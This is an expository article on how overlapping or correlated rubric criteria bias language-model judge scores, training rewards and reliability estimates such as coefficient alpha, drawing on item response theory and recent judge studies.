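# Local dependence among rubric items in language model grading and training

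## Rubric scoring and the assumption that criteria are independent

A rubric is a list of requirements for a piece of work, each called a *criterion* or rubric item. Developers use rubrics to grade language models' responses to open-ended requests, which have no answer key. A second language model, the judge, reads the response and gives a *verdict* on each criterion, usually 1 for met and 0 for not met. Developers add up the verdicts and use the total as a benchmark score or as a reward in training.

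Adding the verdicts treats each one as separate evidence about the response, which it often isn't. Two criteria may cover nearly the same thing, in which case the second verdict mostly repeats the first but still counts in full toward the sum. In psychometrics, the statistics of educational and psychological tests, verdicts are called *locally dependent* when they are still correlated after accounting for the quality of the response.

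### How a rubric becomes a score

HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, consists of 5,000 realistic medical conversations. Physicians wrote the rubrics, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for faults such as harmful advice. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe the scoring in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*. The program adds the points of every criterion that the response meets, divides by the sum of the rubric's positive points, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for agents that synthesise clinical evidence, uses the same formula.

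The judge usually scores the criteria one at a time. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports a test of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, in which GPT-4.1 received each criterion in a separate request. The test used 41,180 criteria for 3,474 overviews, with a median of 12 and a maximum of 48 per overview.

One of the rubrics that Ravichandran and colleagues print shows how criteria can overlap. A clinician writes that a haemophilia patient has a joint bleed that won't stop and that the patient's blood pressure is falling. The rubric has four criteria:

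- tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences (+10)
- fails to direct the user to call emergency help (−10)
- mentions fluid resuscitation (+7)
- gives specific dosing for factor replacement (+8)

The response mentioned fluids but gave no dose and never told the clinician to call for help. Its total is −10 + 7 = −3 out of a possible 25, which clips to 0. If it had opened with a call for help and changed nothing else, it would have scored 17 out of 25, or 0.68. That one sentence would have changed both verdicts, whereas a call for help in the last line would have changed only one, avoiding the −10 without earning the +10, for a score of 0.28. The physicians may well have wanted the omission to weigh this much, but anyone who read the two verdicts as separate findings about the response would be counting the same omission twice.

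### Rubrics as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model in training (the *policy*) samples several responses (*rollouts*) to the same prompt, and the training algorithm makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. For mathematics or code, a program can often check the answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to medical and scientific questions where such a check isn't enough. For each prompt, a language model wrote a rubric from a reference answer, and a judge applied it to 16 rollouts.

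They compared two ways of turning the rubric into a reward. In *explicit aggregation* the judge gives a verdict $G_j$ on each criterion $j$, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j G_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

This is the *points reward*, and its weights $w_j$ are fixed in advance. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. They phrased pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation"), so a response earns the points by avoiding the fault. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge sees the whole rubric at once and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation did best overall, with a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench over training on a judge's rating without a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control but sometimes brittle.

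The explicit version is much better for studying dependence because it records a verdict for every rollout and criterion, so one can check which criteria have correlated verdicts. One cannot tell from a single rating whether the judge discounted overlapping criteria or counted them twice.

Gunjal and colleagues also ask that each criterion be self-contained, meaning that a judge can assess it in isolation. Self-contained criteria can still be statistically dependent. One of their medical rubrics concerns a patient who needs sodium bicarbonate. A criterion worth 5 points requires the response to apply the dosing formula correctly, and another, worth 3, requires it to show the steps from 40 × 65 × 0.3 to 780. A judge can check either without looking at the other, but a response that gets the formula wrong will rarely show the right steps, so the first verdict strongly predicts the second.

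The reward then goes through one more step. Gunjal and colleagues trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each rollout only with the others in its group, that is, with the other responses to the same prompt. The *advantage* of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}$$

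where $N$ is the number of rollouts in the group. A positive advantage makes every token of the rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If all rollouts receive the same reward, the denominator is zero, so later versions such as the one in *OR Else* (2026) put a small floor under it.

Because the formula subtracts the mean, only criteria whose scores differ across rollouts affect which rollouts come out ahead. A group of criteria whose scores vary together can therefore dominate the ranking. A later section gives the calculation.

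### The item response model

Judging whether two verdicts are separate evidence requires saying what they are evidence of. In item response theory, answers to a test are evidence of the test-taker's ability, which nobody observes directly. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, trace its foundations as a theory of testing to work by Georg Rasch, Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick in the 1960s. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, apply the theory to rubrics. The response replaces the test-taker, the criterion replaces the test question, and *latent quality*, written $z$, replaces ability.

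The two-parameter logistic model gives the probability that a response of quality $z$ meets criterion $j$:

$$P_j(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(z - b_j)}}$$

The *difficulty* $b_j$ is the quality at which a response meets the criterion half the time. The *discrimination* $a_j$, a positive number, governs how sharply the pass rate rises with quality around that point. Take a response whose quality lies one unit above the difficulty. With $a_j = 1$ it meets the criterion with probability 0.73, and with $a_j = 2$ the probability is 0.88. One unit below, the figures are 0.27 and 0.12. The second criterion separates the two responses much better. (Yazdani and colleagues replace the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape.)

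A criterion's points record how much somebody thinks it should count, while its discrimination measures how much its verdict reveals about quality. An important criterion that almost every response meets reveals very little. Yazdani and colleagues show that, under the logistic model, the estimate of quality ranks rollouts by the sum of the discriminations of the criteria they meet. A points reward therefore gives the same ranking if its weights are proportional to the discriminations. A plain count of criteria met is enough only when all discriminations are equal. This special case is the Rasch model, and Truong and Koyejo (2025) point out in their textbook *AI Measurement Science* that anyone who reports an average score without further comment is relying on it.

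*Fisher information* measures how precisely a verdict locates quality. For the logistic model it is

$$I_j(z) = a_j^2\, P_j(z)\,\bigl(1 - P_j(z)\bigr)$$

A criterion's information is largest where the outcome is most uncertain, at $P_j = 0.5$. There, a criterion with $a_j = 1$ gives 0.25 units of information, compared with about 0.01 when responses meet it 99% of the time. Doubling the discrimination quadruples the information at the peak. The information in a whole rubric is the sum over its criteria, and the reciprocal of that sum approximates the squared standard error of the quality estimate, so four times as many equally informative criteria would halve the standard error. But the simple sum is valid only under local independence, a condition that Truong and Koyejo mention in passing.

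### Local independence

*Local independence* means that once quality is fixed, the verdicts are statistically independent. In the model, the probability of a whole pattern of verdicts $G_1, \dots, G_K$ on a rubric of $K$ criteria is then a product with one factor per criterion:

$$P(G_1,\dots,G_K \mid z) = \prod_{j=1}^{K} P_j(z)^{G_j}\,\bigl(1 - P_j(z)\bigr)^{1-G_j}$$

Each factor is the probability of the verdict the judge gave. For two criteria, the condition holds when, among responses of the same quality, the share that meet both equals the product of the shares that meet each. *Local dependence* is any departure from this, in either direction.

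None of this says that verdicts should be uncorrelated. They should correlate, and a rubric whose criteria had nothing to do with one another would not be measuring any common quality. Suppose half of all responses are good and half are poor. Good responses meet each of two criteria with probability 0.9, poor ones with probability 0.1, and within each half the two verdicts are independent. Across all responses, the share that meet both is

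$$0.5 \times 0.81 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.41$$

Responses meet each criterion half the time, so if the two verdicts were unrelated overall, a response would meet both criteria with probability 0.25. The correlation between the verdicts is 0.64, and it comes entirely from differences in quality between responses, with no local dependence.

If 88% of the good responses meet both criteria instead of 81%, the extra seven points are local dependence. Differences in quality can't explain them, because these responses are all equally good.

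Verdicts on different criteria can be strongly correlated yet show little local dependence. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) describes a judge that graded documents for a search task on five criteria. The raw correlations between the criteria averaged 0.60 in absolute value. The analysis also used Q3, which correlates the residuals of two verdicts after an item response model has accounted for quality. Q3 averaged 0.123 in absolute value, below the study's warning threshold of 0.2. The raw correlations alone would have made this rubric seem far more redundant than it was. However, a low average can hide strong dependence between two particular criteria, and another rubric could easily show more dependence overall.

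Whether criteria are locally independent depends on what $z$ stands for. If $z$ is the overall quality of an answer, two criteria about style will probably stay associated at fixed $z$, since equally good answers can differ in style. The association may disappear if the quality of the style is also held fixed. Local dependence is therefore often a sign that the verdicts reflect more than one thing, and it may be the statistical model that needs changing rather than the rubric.

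Researchers who apply item response models to rubrics generally assume local independence. Yazdani and colleagues rely on this assumption to prove that, for small differences in quality, no single number computed from the verdicts separates signal from noise better than the score their model uses. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) addresses the risk more explicitly, warning that verdicts on the same output may remain dependent at fixed quality. It names Q3 as the appropriate check, but its experiments do not include that check, so it lists local dependence as a limitation.

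### A running example: explaining a medicine

Suppose a patient asks a language model to explain a medicine, and a judge grades the response on six criteria:

1. uses plain language
2. avoids jargon
3. defines technical terms
4. readable by a layperson
5. gives the correct maximum dose
6. names the main interaction

Every item on this list is reasonable, and a judge could assess each on its own, but the first four seem to add little to one another. If a response uses plain language, it probably avoids jargon and a layperson can probably read it. This holds even among responses of equal overall quality, because a response can be clear but wrong on the dose, or correct but hard to read. Careful responses will also tend to satisfy both criteria 5 and 6, but the maximum dose and the main interaction are separate facts. Among responses of equal quality, there is no obvious reason why knowing the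 verdict on one should help much in predicting the other.

The first four criteria must fall somewhere between four separate pieces of evidence and one question asked four times, and they probably don't all overlap to the same degree. "Defines technical terms" seems the least closely related to the others. A response with no technical terms avoids jargon perfectly but has nothing to define, so it isn't clear whether a judge should mark that criterion as met.

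*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) reports that language models sometimes write the same criterion twice, word for word, within a single rubric. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) illustrates the harm from overlapping criteria with two answers to a question about longer hours. One answer explains both the benefits and the drawbacks. The other is less informative, but it scores higher when all criteria have equal weight because it makes a recommendation that satisfies three overlapping criteria.

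Overlapping criteria can be worth keeping. *Many Voices, One Reward* collects criteria from language models in several different roles, removing exact duplicates but keeping criteria that are merely similar. It argues that when several roles independently stress the same point, their agreement can signal that the point is important. This is a sound reason to give the point more weight. If the medicine rubric's author wants readability to make up two thirds of the reward, four equally weighted criteria out of six will do that. But asking about readability four times does not provide four times as much evidence of how good the response is. Few rubrics record whether their author meant overlapping criteria to add weight or evidence, and a rubric that a language model wrote may not reflect any decision about it.

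### Reading passages and testlets

Test developers faced the same problem long before language models. Reading tests ask several questions about each passage because a single question would waste most of the time spent reading it. A reader who already knows the subject has an advantage on all of the questions, and one who misreads the opening paragraph may get several wrong. The answers are then correlated for reasons other than general reading ability.

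Wainer, Bradlow and Wang (2007), in *What's a Testlet and Why Do We Need Them?*, explain that as a test developer writes more questions about a 250-word passage, it becomes harder to ask about something new. Eventually, another question adds too little independent information to justify asking it. The dependence among the questions limits what the developer can learn about the examinee from that passage, however many questions the developer writes.

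Such a packet of questions is called a *testlet*. Howard Wainer and Gerard Kiely proposed the term in a 1987 article, and it already appears in the report version, *CATs, Testlets, and Test Construction* (Wainer and Kiely, 1986). They were mainly concerned with computerized adaptive testing, in which a program picks each question based on the examinee's earlier answers and can easily combine questions that interfere with one another. Wainer and colleagues give the example of a question that mentions "carbon dioxide (CO2)" in passing, followed by one that asks for the symbol for carbon dioxide. On a fixed test everyone gets the same hint, but on an adaptive test only some examinees do. Treating the packet as the unit of the test lets developers check its contents in advance.

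The word "testlet" has since come to cover any group of items that share something besides the quality the test is meant to measure. Criteria 1 to 4 of the medicine rubric are a testlet in this sense, because they share readability the way questions about the same passage share that passage. Psychometricians have models that give each testlet its own hidden variable. The rubric is less like the carbon dioxide questions, because an examinee can use a hint from one question on the next, whereas a response is normally complete before the judge applies the first criterion. If verdicts on a rubric depend on one another, the cause must be in the response, the criteria or the judge.

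## Why verdicts on different criteria move together

In *Local Dependence Indexes for Item Pairs Using Item Response Theory* (1997), Wen-Hung Chen and David Thissen distinguished two kinds of local dependence between test items, both of which also occur in rubrics. *Surface dependence* arises when two items are so similar that people tend to give the same answer to both. *Underlying dependence* arises when a group of items draws on a second trait besides the one the test is meant to measure. In the medicine rubric, "uses plain language" and "avoids jargon" show surface dependence because they are near-duplicates. The four readability criteria probably show underlying dependence, with clarity as the second trait.

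Chen and Thissen modelled surface dependence as copying. With probability $\pi$ the answer to the second item repeats the answer to the first, and otherwise the two are independent. If responses of a given quality meet each criterion with probability $P$, the share that meets both is

$$\pi P + (1-\pi)P^2$$

and the correlation between the two verdicts at that quality is exactly $\pi$. With $P = 0.5$ and $\pi = 0.36$, the share is 0.34, compared with 0.25 under local independence.

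Underlying dependence can produce the same figure. Suppose that, in a set of equally good responses, half are clear and half are unclear. Clear responses meet each criterion with probability 0.8, unclear ones with probability 0.2, and nothing else links the verdicts. The share that meets both criteria is 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.34. Nobody could distinguish the two situations using only this pair of verdicts. A third criterion that depends on clarity would help, because it would correlate with both of the others, whereas copying a verdict between two near-duplicates needn't affect the third.

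Anyone revising a rubric can merge two near-duplicate criteria and lose almost no information, but merging criteria that share a second trait usually loses more, because each one also measures something the others don't.

### Overlap, splitting and prerequisites

When two criteria overlap in wording, the judge applies nearly the same test to the same sentences twice. The verdicts agree on almost every response, and where they disagree, the judge has probably just been inconsistent. These two criteria are then very strongly correlated, while the rest of the rubric may be unaffected.

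Criteria with different names can still overlap in their descriptions. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. Their judge prompt lists correctness and conciseness as separate criteria, but the description of each adds that short answers typically score higher on it. A judge that follows both descriptions will reward brevity twice. The prompt also includes an instruction not to mix criteria, but this doesn't remove the overlap written into the descriptions.

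Splitting a broad criterion into parts has a different effect, producing a block of moderately correlated verdicts. Rubric guidelines tend to encourage splitting. For example, *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, requires every rubric item to test exactly one aspect. Suppose an author splits "explains how to take the medicine" into the dose, the timing, whether to take it with food, and what to do after a missed dose. A response can meet any one of these criteria without the others. But a response that includes a paragraph on taking the medicine will probably meet most of them, and one that focuses on side effects will meet few, because all four depend on whether the response covers the topic.

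*GIM* also requires items to be independent, meaning that the score on one doesn't depend on the others. This is easy to satisfy as a scoring rule but much harder as a statistical property. Splitting criteria more finely makes statistical independence harder still, because each new part joins an existing block.

When one criterion is a prerequisite for another, a response that fails the first also fails the second, but a response that meets the first may still fail the second. For example, a rubric might include "states the maximum dose" and "explains why that maximum matters", where the explanation depends on stating the maximum. If 60% of equally good responses state the maximum and half of those also explain why it matters, 30% meet both criteria. If the verdicts were independent, with the same pass rates of 60% and 30%, only 18% would meet both.

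The correlation in this example is only 0.53, so a search for correlations close to 1 would miss the dependence, even though it is as strong as the two pass rates allow. The empty cell in the two-by-two table of verdicts is a better sign. The sodium bicarbonate criteria that Gunjal and colleagues print come close to this pattern. Some rubrics record such relations as a graph of prerequisites, which a later section describes.

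### Criteria that compete

Dependence can also be negative. A response that covers every interaction of a medicine will rarely be short, so a response that meets a criterion for completeness is less likely to meet one for brevity. If half of the responses of a given quality meet each criterion but only 15% meet both, the correlation between the two verdicts is −0.4.

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Crit*, collected cases where criteria conflict. Nine doctoral students compared pairs of responses to questions about images, considering one criterion at a time. For reasoning problems, the criteria included "reflection and exploration" and "conciseness and efficiency", which are hard to satisfy together. The annotators preferred different responses on different criteria for 109 of 126 reasoning prompts and 206 of 299 open-ended prompts.

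These shares are a poor guide to how common such conflicts are, because the researchers deliberately kept prompts that had them. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, used a less selective set of 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Their annotators favoured different responses on different specific criteria in 10.2% of cases, although ties were very common.

Neither count demonstrates negative dependence. If preferences on two criteria were unrelated, they would still point in opposite directions half the time, leaving ties aside. The case for negative dependence rests mostly on what the criteria require, and one would have to check it against the verdicts from a particular rubric. This check is useful because positive and negative correlations cancel in an average. A rubric with a near-duplicate pair and a competing pair could show an average correlation close to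 zero.

### Length and other surface traits

A trait that no criterion mentions, such as length, can still affect many verdicts. Longer responses contain more material and so meet more criteria that require something to be present. The judge may also be more lenient toward long responses, whatever they contain. Only this leniency makes some verdicts wrong, but both effects may produce similar correlations.

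Mikhailov and colleagues compared twelve language model judges with human annotators on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons, and the humans did so in 60.2%. This gap was 6.5 percentage points for naturalness and 1.4 for relevance. For overall quality, the gap disappeared when the responses differed in length by less than a quarter, and it reached 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long. Since longer responses also differ in content, the comparison can't show that length itself caused the gap.

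The judges also tended to favour responses from their own model family, by an average of 5.7 points for overall quality, 5.3 for naturalness and 1.7 for safety. Naturalness was therefore among the criteria more affected by both tendencies. A surface trait like this produces weaker correlations than a duplicated criterion does, but it produces them across much of the rubric, and their strength varies. The effect of length can even reverse for a criterion such as conciseness.

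### Halo

Raters often let their general impression of a piece of work influence their scores on separate criteria. An examiner who finds an essay impressive may mark its grammar generously. Psychologists call this *halo* and have studied it in human raters since Edward Thorndike's work in 1920.

Halo causes local dependence only to the extent that the judge's impression of the response is wrong. If the impression always matched the response's true quality, holding quality fixed would hold the impression fixed too, and no extra correlation would remain. But when a judge likes a response more than it deserves, all the verdicts on it shift upward together.

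Human raters differ in how well they distinguish between criteria. SummEval is a set of 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowd workers rated on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. According to *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the crowd workers rated the four criteria almost interchangeably, while the experts distinguished between them.

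Feuer and colleagues report some of the highest correlations for language model judges. Four judges compared responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, each giving all five scores and an overall verdict in one pass. Averaged over the judges, the rank correlation exceeded 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges couldn't meaningfully distinguish the criteria.

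That conclusion seems too strong for the evidence. The correlations don't control for quality, and the models compared ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. A model that produces incoherent text will lose on correctness, completeness and style alike, so even a perfect judge would give strongly correlated scores.

They also found that the five scores explained only about a tenth of the variance in the overall verdict for one judge, DeepSeek-R1-32B without explicit reasoning. If a single impression had determined all six judgments, the five scores should have predicted the overall verdict well. Measuring halo requires removing the effect of quality first.

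### Sunkavalli's audit of essay graders

Sunkavalli (2026) did this in *LLM Judges as Raters*, a preregistered study of essay grading. Twelve judges from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school exam, using the exam's five competencies. Each judge scored every essay three times, and each call returned all five scores.

The analysis uses a many-facet Rasch model, which extends the Rasch model to include the rater. The probability $P_k$ that judge $j$ gives essay $n$ the score category $k$ rather than $k-1$ on competency $d$, in repetition $r$, follows

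$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \rho_r - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the quality of the essay, $\alpha_j$ the severity of the judge and $\delta_d$ the difficulty of the competency. The terms $\rho_r$ and $\tau_k$ adjust for the repetition and the score category. The model predicts a score for each combination, and the residual is the standardised difference between the actual and predicted scores. If a judge scores an essay higher than predicted on both grammar and argument, both residuals are positive. Sunkavalli defines a judge's halo as the mean correlation between residuals over the ten pairs of competencies.

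Halo ranged from .15 to .49, with a mean of .264. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had the lowest values and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite the highest. The raw correlations between competencies were much higher, from .48 to .79, but Sunkavalli attributes most of that correlation to real differences in ability.

Scores from Sonnet 4.5 and Nova 2 Lite correlated almost equally with the human totals, at .51 and .50, although one model had three times the halo of the other. Someone choosing a judge by its agreement with human scores would therefore have missed this difference.

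The study then compared the judges with trained human raters, and the result depended on the method of comparison. The preregistered comparison used human scores from ASAP, a corpus of English essays with two trained raters per essay. Two of its essay sets have separate scores for several traits. The raters' halo was between .00 and .07 on one set and .26 on the other, which gave a pooled baseline of .148. The judges' mean halo exceeded this baseline by .116, just over the preregistered margin of .10.

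But the judges and the humans had scored different essays, in different languages, on different rubrics. After an independent review raised this problem, Sunkavalli had eleven of the twelve judges score the ASAP essays on the same traits as the human raters. The provider had withdrawn the twelfth judge during the study. He then fitted one model for each essay set, using the judges' and humans' scores together.

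| ASAP essay set | Human halo, humans fitted alone | Human halo, fitted with judges | Judge halo, fitted with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | .00 to .07 | .36 and .47 | .07 to .36 (median .19) |
| Set 8 | .26 | .53 and .59 | .27 to .58 (median .37) |

This time the result was reversed, and no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. The judges' halo was broadly similar to what it had been on the Portuguese essays, so the reversal came mostly from the human raters, whose halo was much higher.

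The likely reason is how the model estimates each essay's quality. With only two human raters, the estimate follows their impressions closely, so little of those impressions remains in the residuals. Adding eleven judges moves the estimate toward the judges' consensus. A human who likes an essay more than the judges do then has positive residuals on every trait, which counts as halo. If this is right, the first comparison understated human halo and the second may overstate it.

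Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved until someone runs a preregistered comparison on the same essays. He also concedes that he might not have run the check if the original result had gone the other way. He warns that halo values depend so much on the instrument and the calibration that one can't compare them between studies that differ in either. A judge with a halo of .30 in one paper isn't necessarily worse than a judge with .20 in another.

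### Scoring criteria together or separately

Researchers often recommend giving the judge one criterion per call, so that it can't carry an impression from one score to the next. Sunkavalli tested this with the six cheapest judges on 125 of the Portuguese essays, in 3,750 calls. Median halo fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six judges improved. The test was exploratory, and the judges gave short answers without reasoning, but it is the most direct evidence that scoring criteria together adds to the dependence.

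In a joint call, the judge writes its verdicts one after another, so an earlier verdict can also influence a later one, much as one test question can give away the answer to the next. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) identifies the order of the criteria as a separate source of bias when one prompt scores several of them.

However, scoring the criteria separately doesn't seem to make the verdicts more accurate. Mikhailov and colleagues ran all twelve of their judges both ways and measured agreement with the human annotators by macro-F1, which weights the three possible answers (first response, second response or tie) equally. Without written rationales, separating the criteria lowered macro-F1 by only 0.2 points. When the judges had to write a rationale before each verdict, separating the criteria lowered it by 3.0 points on average, and every judge did worse.

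These findings are compatible with Sunkavalli's. If a judge can't tell whether a response is truthful, relying on its overall impression of the response could make that verdict more accurate. The problem arises only when someone adds up the verdicts and so counts the same impression five times. It may also matter that a single annotator labelled all five criteria for each pair of responses, since any halo in those labels would favour judges with a similar halo.

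Feuer and colleagues found that scoring correctness, conciseness and style separately changed the absolute scores dramatically but left the ranking of models largely the same. This suggests that the high correlations in their study didn't come mainly from scoring the criteria together. The result is consistent with the correlations reflecting large differences between models.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, investigated whether cheap classifiers could replace LLM judges. They ran three LLM judges in both modes on 5,003 response-criterion pairs, and their conclusions held in both. They still used separate scoring as their main condition because of the risk of halo. They note that separate scoring multiplies the number of requests by the number of criteria but raises the cost by far less.

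Most of this research measures accuracy or rankings, so there is little evidence on dependence itself. Sunkavalli's test covers one corpus and six inexpensive models.

### What separate calls cannot remove

Even if separate calls removed every influence of one verdict on another, the verdicts could remain dependent. Write $x$ for the response and $m_j(x)$ for the probability that the judge marks criterion $j$ as met when it reads $x$. The covariance between two verdicts at fixed quality then splits into two terms:

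$$\mathrm{Cov}(G_1,G_2\mid z) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Cov}(G_1,G_2\mid x)\mid z\bigr] + \mathrm{Cov}\bigl(m_1(x),m_2(x)\mid z\bigr)$$

The first term covers chance variation in the judge. If the judge graded the same response many times, its two verdicts might vary together from one call to the next. Grading the two criteria in separate calls with independent sampling makes this term zero.

The second term comes from differences between responses of equal quality. Grading each criterion in a separate call may reduce it, because a judge that sees only one criterion may apply it more strictly, but generally can't eliminate it. Suppose a judge never makes a mistake, and the responses are either clear or full of jargon. Even in separate calls, the judge will give "uses plain language" and "avoids jargon" the same verdict every time. It could break the correlation only by getting some verdicts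 wrong. The same is true when one criterion is a prerequisite for another, or when meeting one leaves less room in the response to meet the other.

Some of the judge's own biases also belong to the second term. A judge that favours long responses can do so in every call, and it can form the same general impression each time it reads the response.

The *Multi-Crit* results suggest that this happens. Xiong and colleagues gave 25 judges one criterion per call and examined the prompts where humans preferred different responses on different criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the open-ended prompts, detecting at least one conflict in 66.5% of them. In the remaining third, it preferred the same response on both criteria whenever the annotators had favored different ones. GPT-4o did best on reasoning problems, at 84.4%. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

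A small judge can do worse. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on single criteria from HealthBench. For each criterion, the judge saw one response written to meet it and one written to violate it. Its verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they reversed the criterion and kept the response the same, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for responses from one model and 32.2% for another.

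Another language model wrote the altered responses and criteria, so some of the failures may be due to faulty test material. An unchanged verdict also doesn't always create dependence. A judge that marks everything as met produces no correlation, because its verdicts never vary. The problem arises when verdicts depend on the response but not on the criterion, and the experiment doesn't show how often that happened.

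Better judges can keep criteria fairly separate. Haldar and colleagues had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with 27 billion parameters, score the SummEval summaries on one criterion per prompt. The models' scores on different criteria were related in a pattern closer to the experts' than to the crowd workers', although neither model's scores grouped the criteria as the experts' did.

They also searched the models for features, meaning recurring patterns of activation, that fired more often either on summaries the experts had rated well or on those they had rated badly. To see how much the choice of features varied by chance, they selected features for the same criterion from two halves of the data. The two sets overlapped by 0.86 for Gemma and 0.83 for Qwen. The overlap between features for two different criteria was lower, at 0.62 for Gemma and 0.40 for Qwen. Both models therefore represented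 the criteria differently, but with considerable overlap, especially in Gemma. Some of that overlap may be legitimate, since an incoherent summary often has other faults.

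## How dependent criteria inflate reliability and precision

Anyone who ranks responses by rubric total needs to know how much of the difference between two totals is real. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in scores that reflects true differences between the responses. At a reliability of 0.8, one fifth of the variance is measurement error.

Nobody observes the true differences in quality, so statisticians usually infer reliability from how well the parts of a test agree. Near-duplicate criteria, a shared second trait and halo all make verdicts agree more than quality alone would. The standard formulas count this extra agreement as real differences in quality, so they overstate the reliability of the total score.

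### Coefficient alpha

The most common estimate is *coefficient alpha*. When every part of the test scores 0 or 1, it goes by the name KR-20, after Kuder and Richardson, who published it in 1937. For $K$ criteria with pass rates $p_j$, and totals whose variance across responses is $s^2$, it is

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

If the verdicts were uncorrelated, the variance of the totals would equal the sum of the verdicts' variances. The further the actual variance exceeds this sum, the higher the reliability coefficient.

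A simplified version, standardized alpha, shows more clearly where local independence enters. Rescale every verdict to have variance 1, and let $r$ be the mean correlation between two criteria. The variance of the total is then $K + K(K-1)r$. Now suppose that each verdict consists of a part that reflects quality and an error, that all the criteria reflect quality equally well, and that the errors are independent. Two verdicts can then correlate only through their quality parts, so each quality part must have variance $r$. These parts rise and fall together, so they contribute $K^2 r$ to the variance of the total. Dividing this by the total variance gives

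$$\alpha = \frac{K^2 r}{K + K(K-1)r} = \frac{K r}{1 + (K-1)r}$$

Alpha rises with the number of criteria because independent errors partly cancel in a sum. If the errors aren't independent, the formula still counts all of $r$, the average correlation between criteria, as due to quality.

### Copying every criterion

Suppose a rubric has five parallel criteria, meaning criteria that reflect quality equally well, and every pair correlates at 0.2. Alpha is 5 × 0.2 / (1 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.56. If the rubric also includes a word-for-word copy of each criterion, and the judge gives each copy the same verdict as the original, every total doubles. The responses keep their order and the relative distances between them, so the true reliability is still 0.56.

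Alpha, however, changes to 0.80. Ten criteria form 45 pairs. Five pairs consist of a criterion and its copy and correlate at 1, while the other 40 correlate at 0.2. The mean correlation is therefore 0.29, which the formula converts to the new alpha.

| Rubric | Mean correlation | Alpha | True reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 distinct criteria | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 10 distinct criteria | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
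| 5 criteria, each appearing twice | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 5 criteria, each appearing three times | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Copying a rubric's existing criteria raises Cronbach's alpha more than writing five new ones would, although only the new ones improve the measurement. An author who revised a rubric to maximise alpha would keep rewording the same few requirements.

Asking an inconsistent judge the same question twice averages out part of its random error, but gives no more information about the response than one answer from a perfectly consistent judge would.

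### Partial overlap

Most overlapping criteria aren't exact copies. Suppose the four readability criteria in the medicine rubric correlate at 0.6 with one another and every other pair correlates at 0.2. The mean correlation over the 15 pairs is then 0.36, and alpha is 0.77. If every pair correlated at 0.2, alpha would be 0.60.

To find the true reliability, split the mean correlation into a part $r_q$ that comes from quality and a part $r_d$ that comes from local dependence. Only $r_q$ belongs in the numerator, while both parts add to the variance of the total:

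$$\text{true reliability} = \frac{K r_q}{1 + (K-1)(r_q + r_d)}$$

With $r_q = 0.2$ and $r_d = 0.16$, the overlap raises alpha from 0.60 to 0.77 but lowers the true reliability from 0.60 to 0.43. The total is now a worse measure of overall quality because differences in readability account for much of its variance.

The same figures imply that, at fixed quality, verdicts on the four readability criteria correlate at (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5. An average of $m$ verdicts whose errors correlate at $\rho$ is as precise as an average of $m / (1 + (m-1)\rho)$ independent ones, so the four criteria provide as much evidence as 1.6 independent criteria would.

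Competing criteria have the opposite effect. If $r_d$ is negative, alpha is too low. Positive and negative dependence cancel in the mean correlation, so alpha can be about right for the total even when individual pairs are far from independent.

All this assumes that the total is meant to measure overall quality. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define reliability as the consistency of scores over replications of a measurement procedure and stress that no single definition of a replication is correct. The investigator has to decide what may vary between replications. Suppose a second author's medicine rubric would also have four readability criteria and two accuracy criteria. Readability would then be part of what both rubrics measure, and the true reliability of the same total would be 0.81. If the second rubric might test anything relevant to a good answer,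 0.43 is the better figure. Alpha is 0.77 in either case because it depends only on the verdicts.

### False precision in item response models

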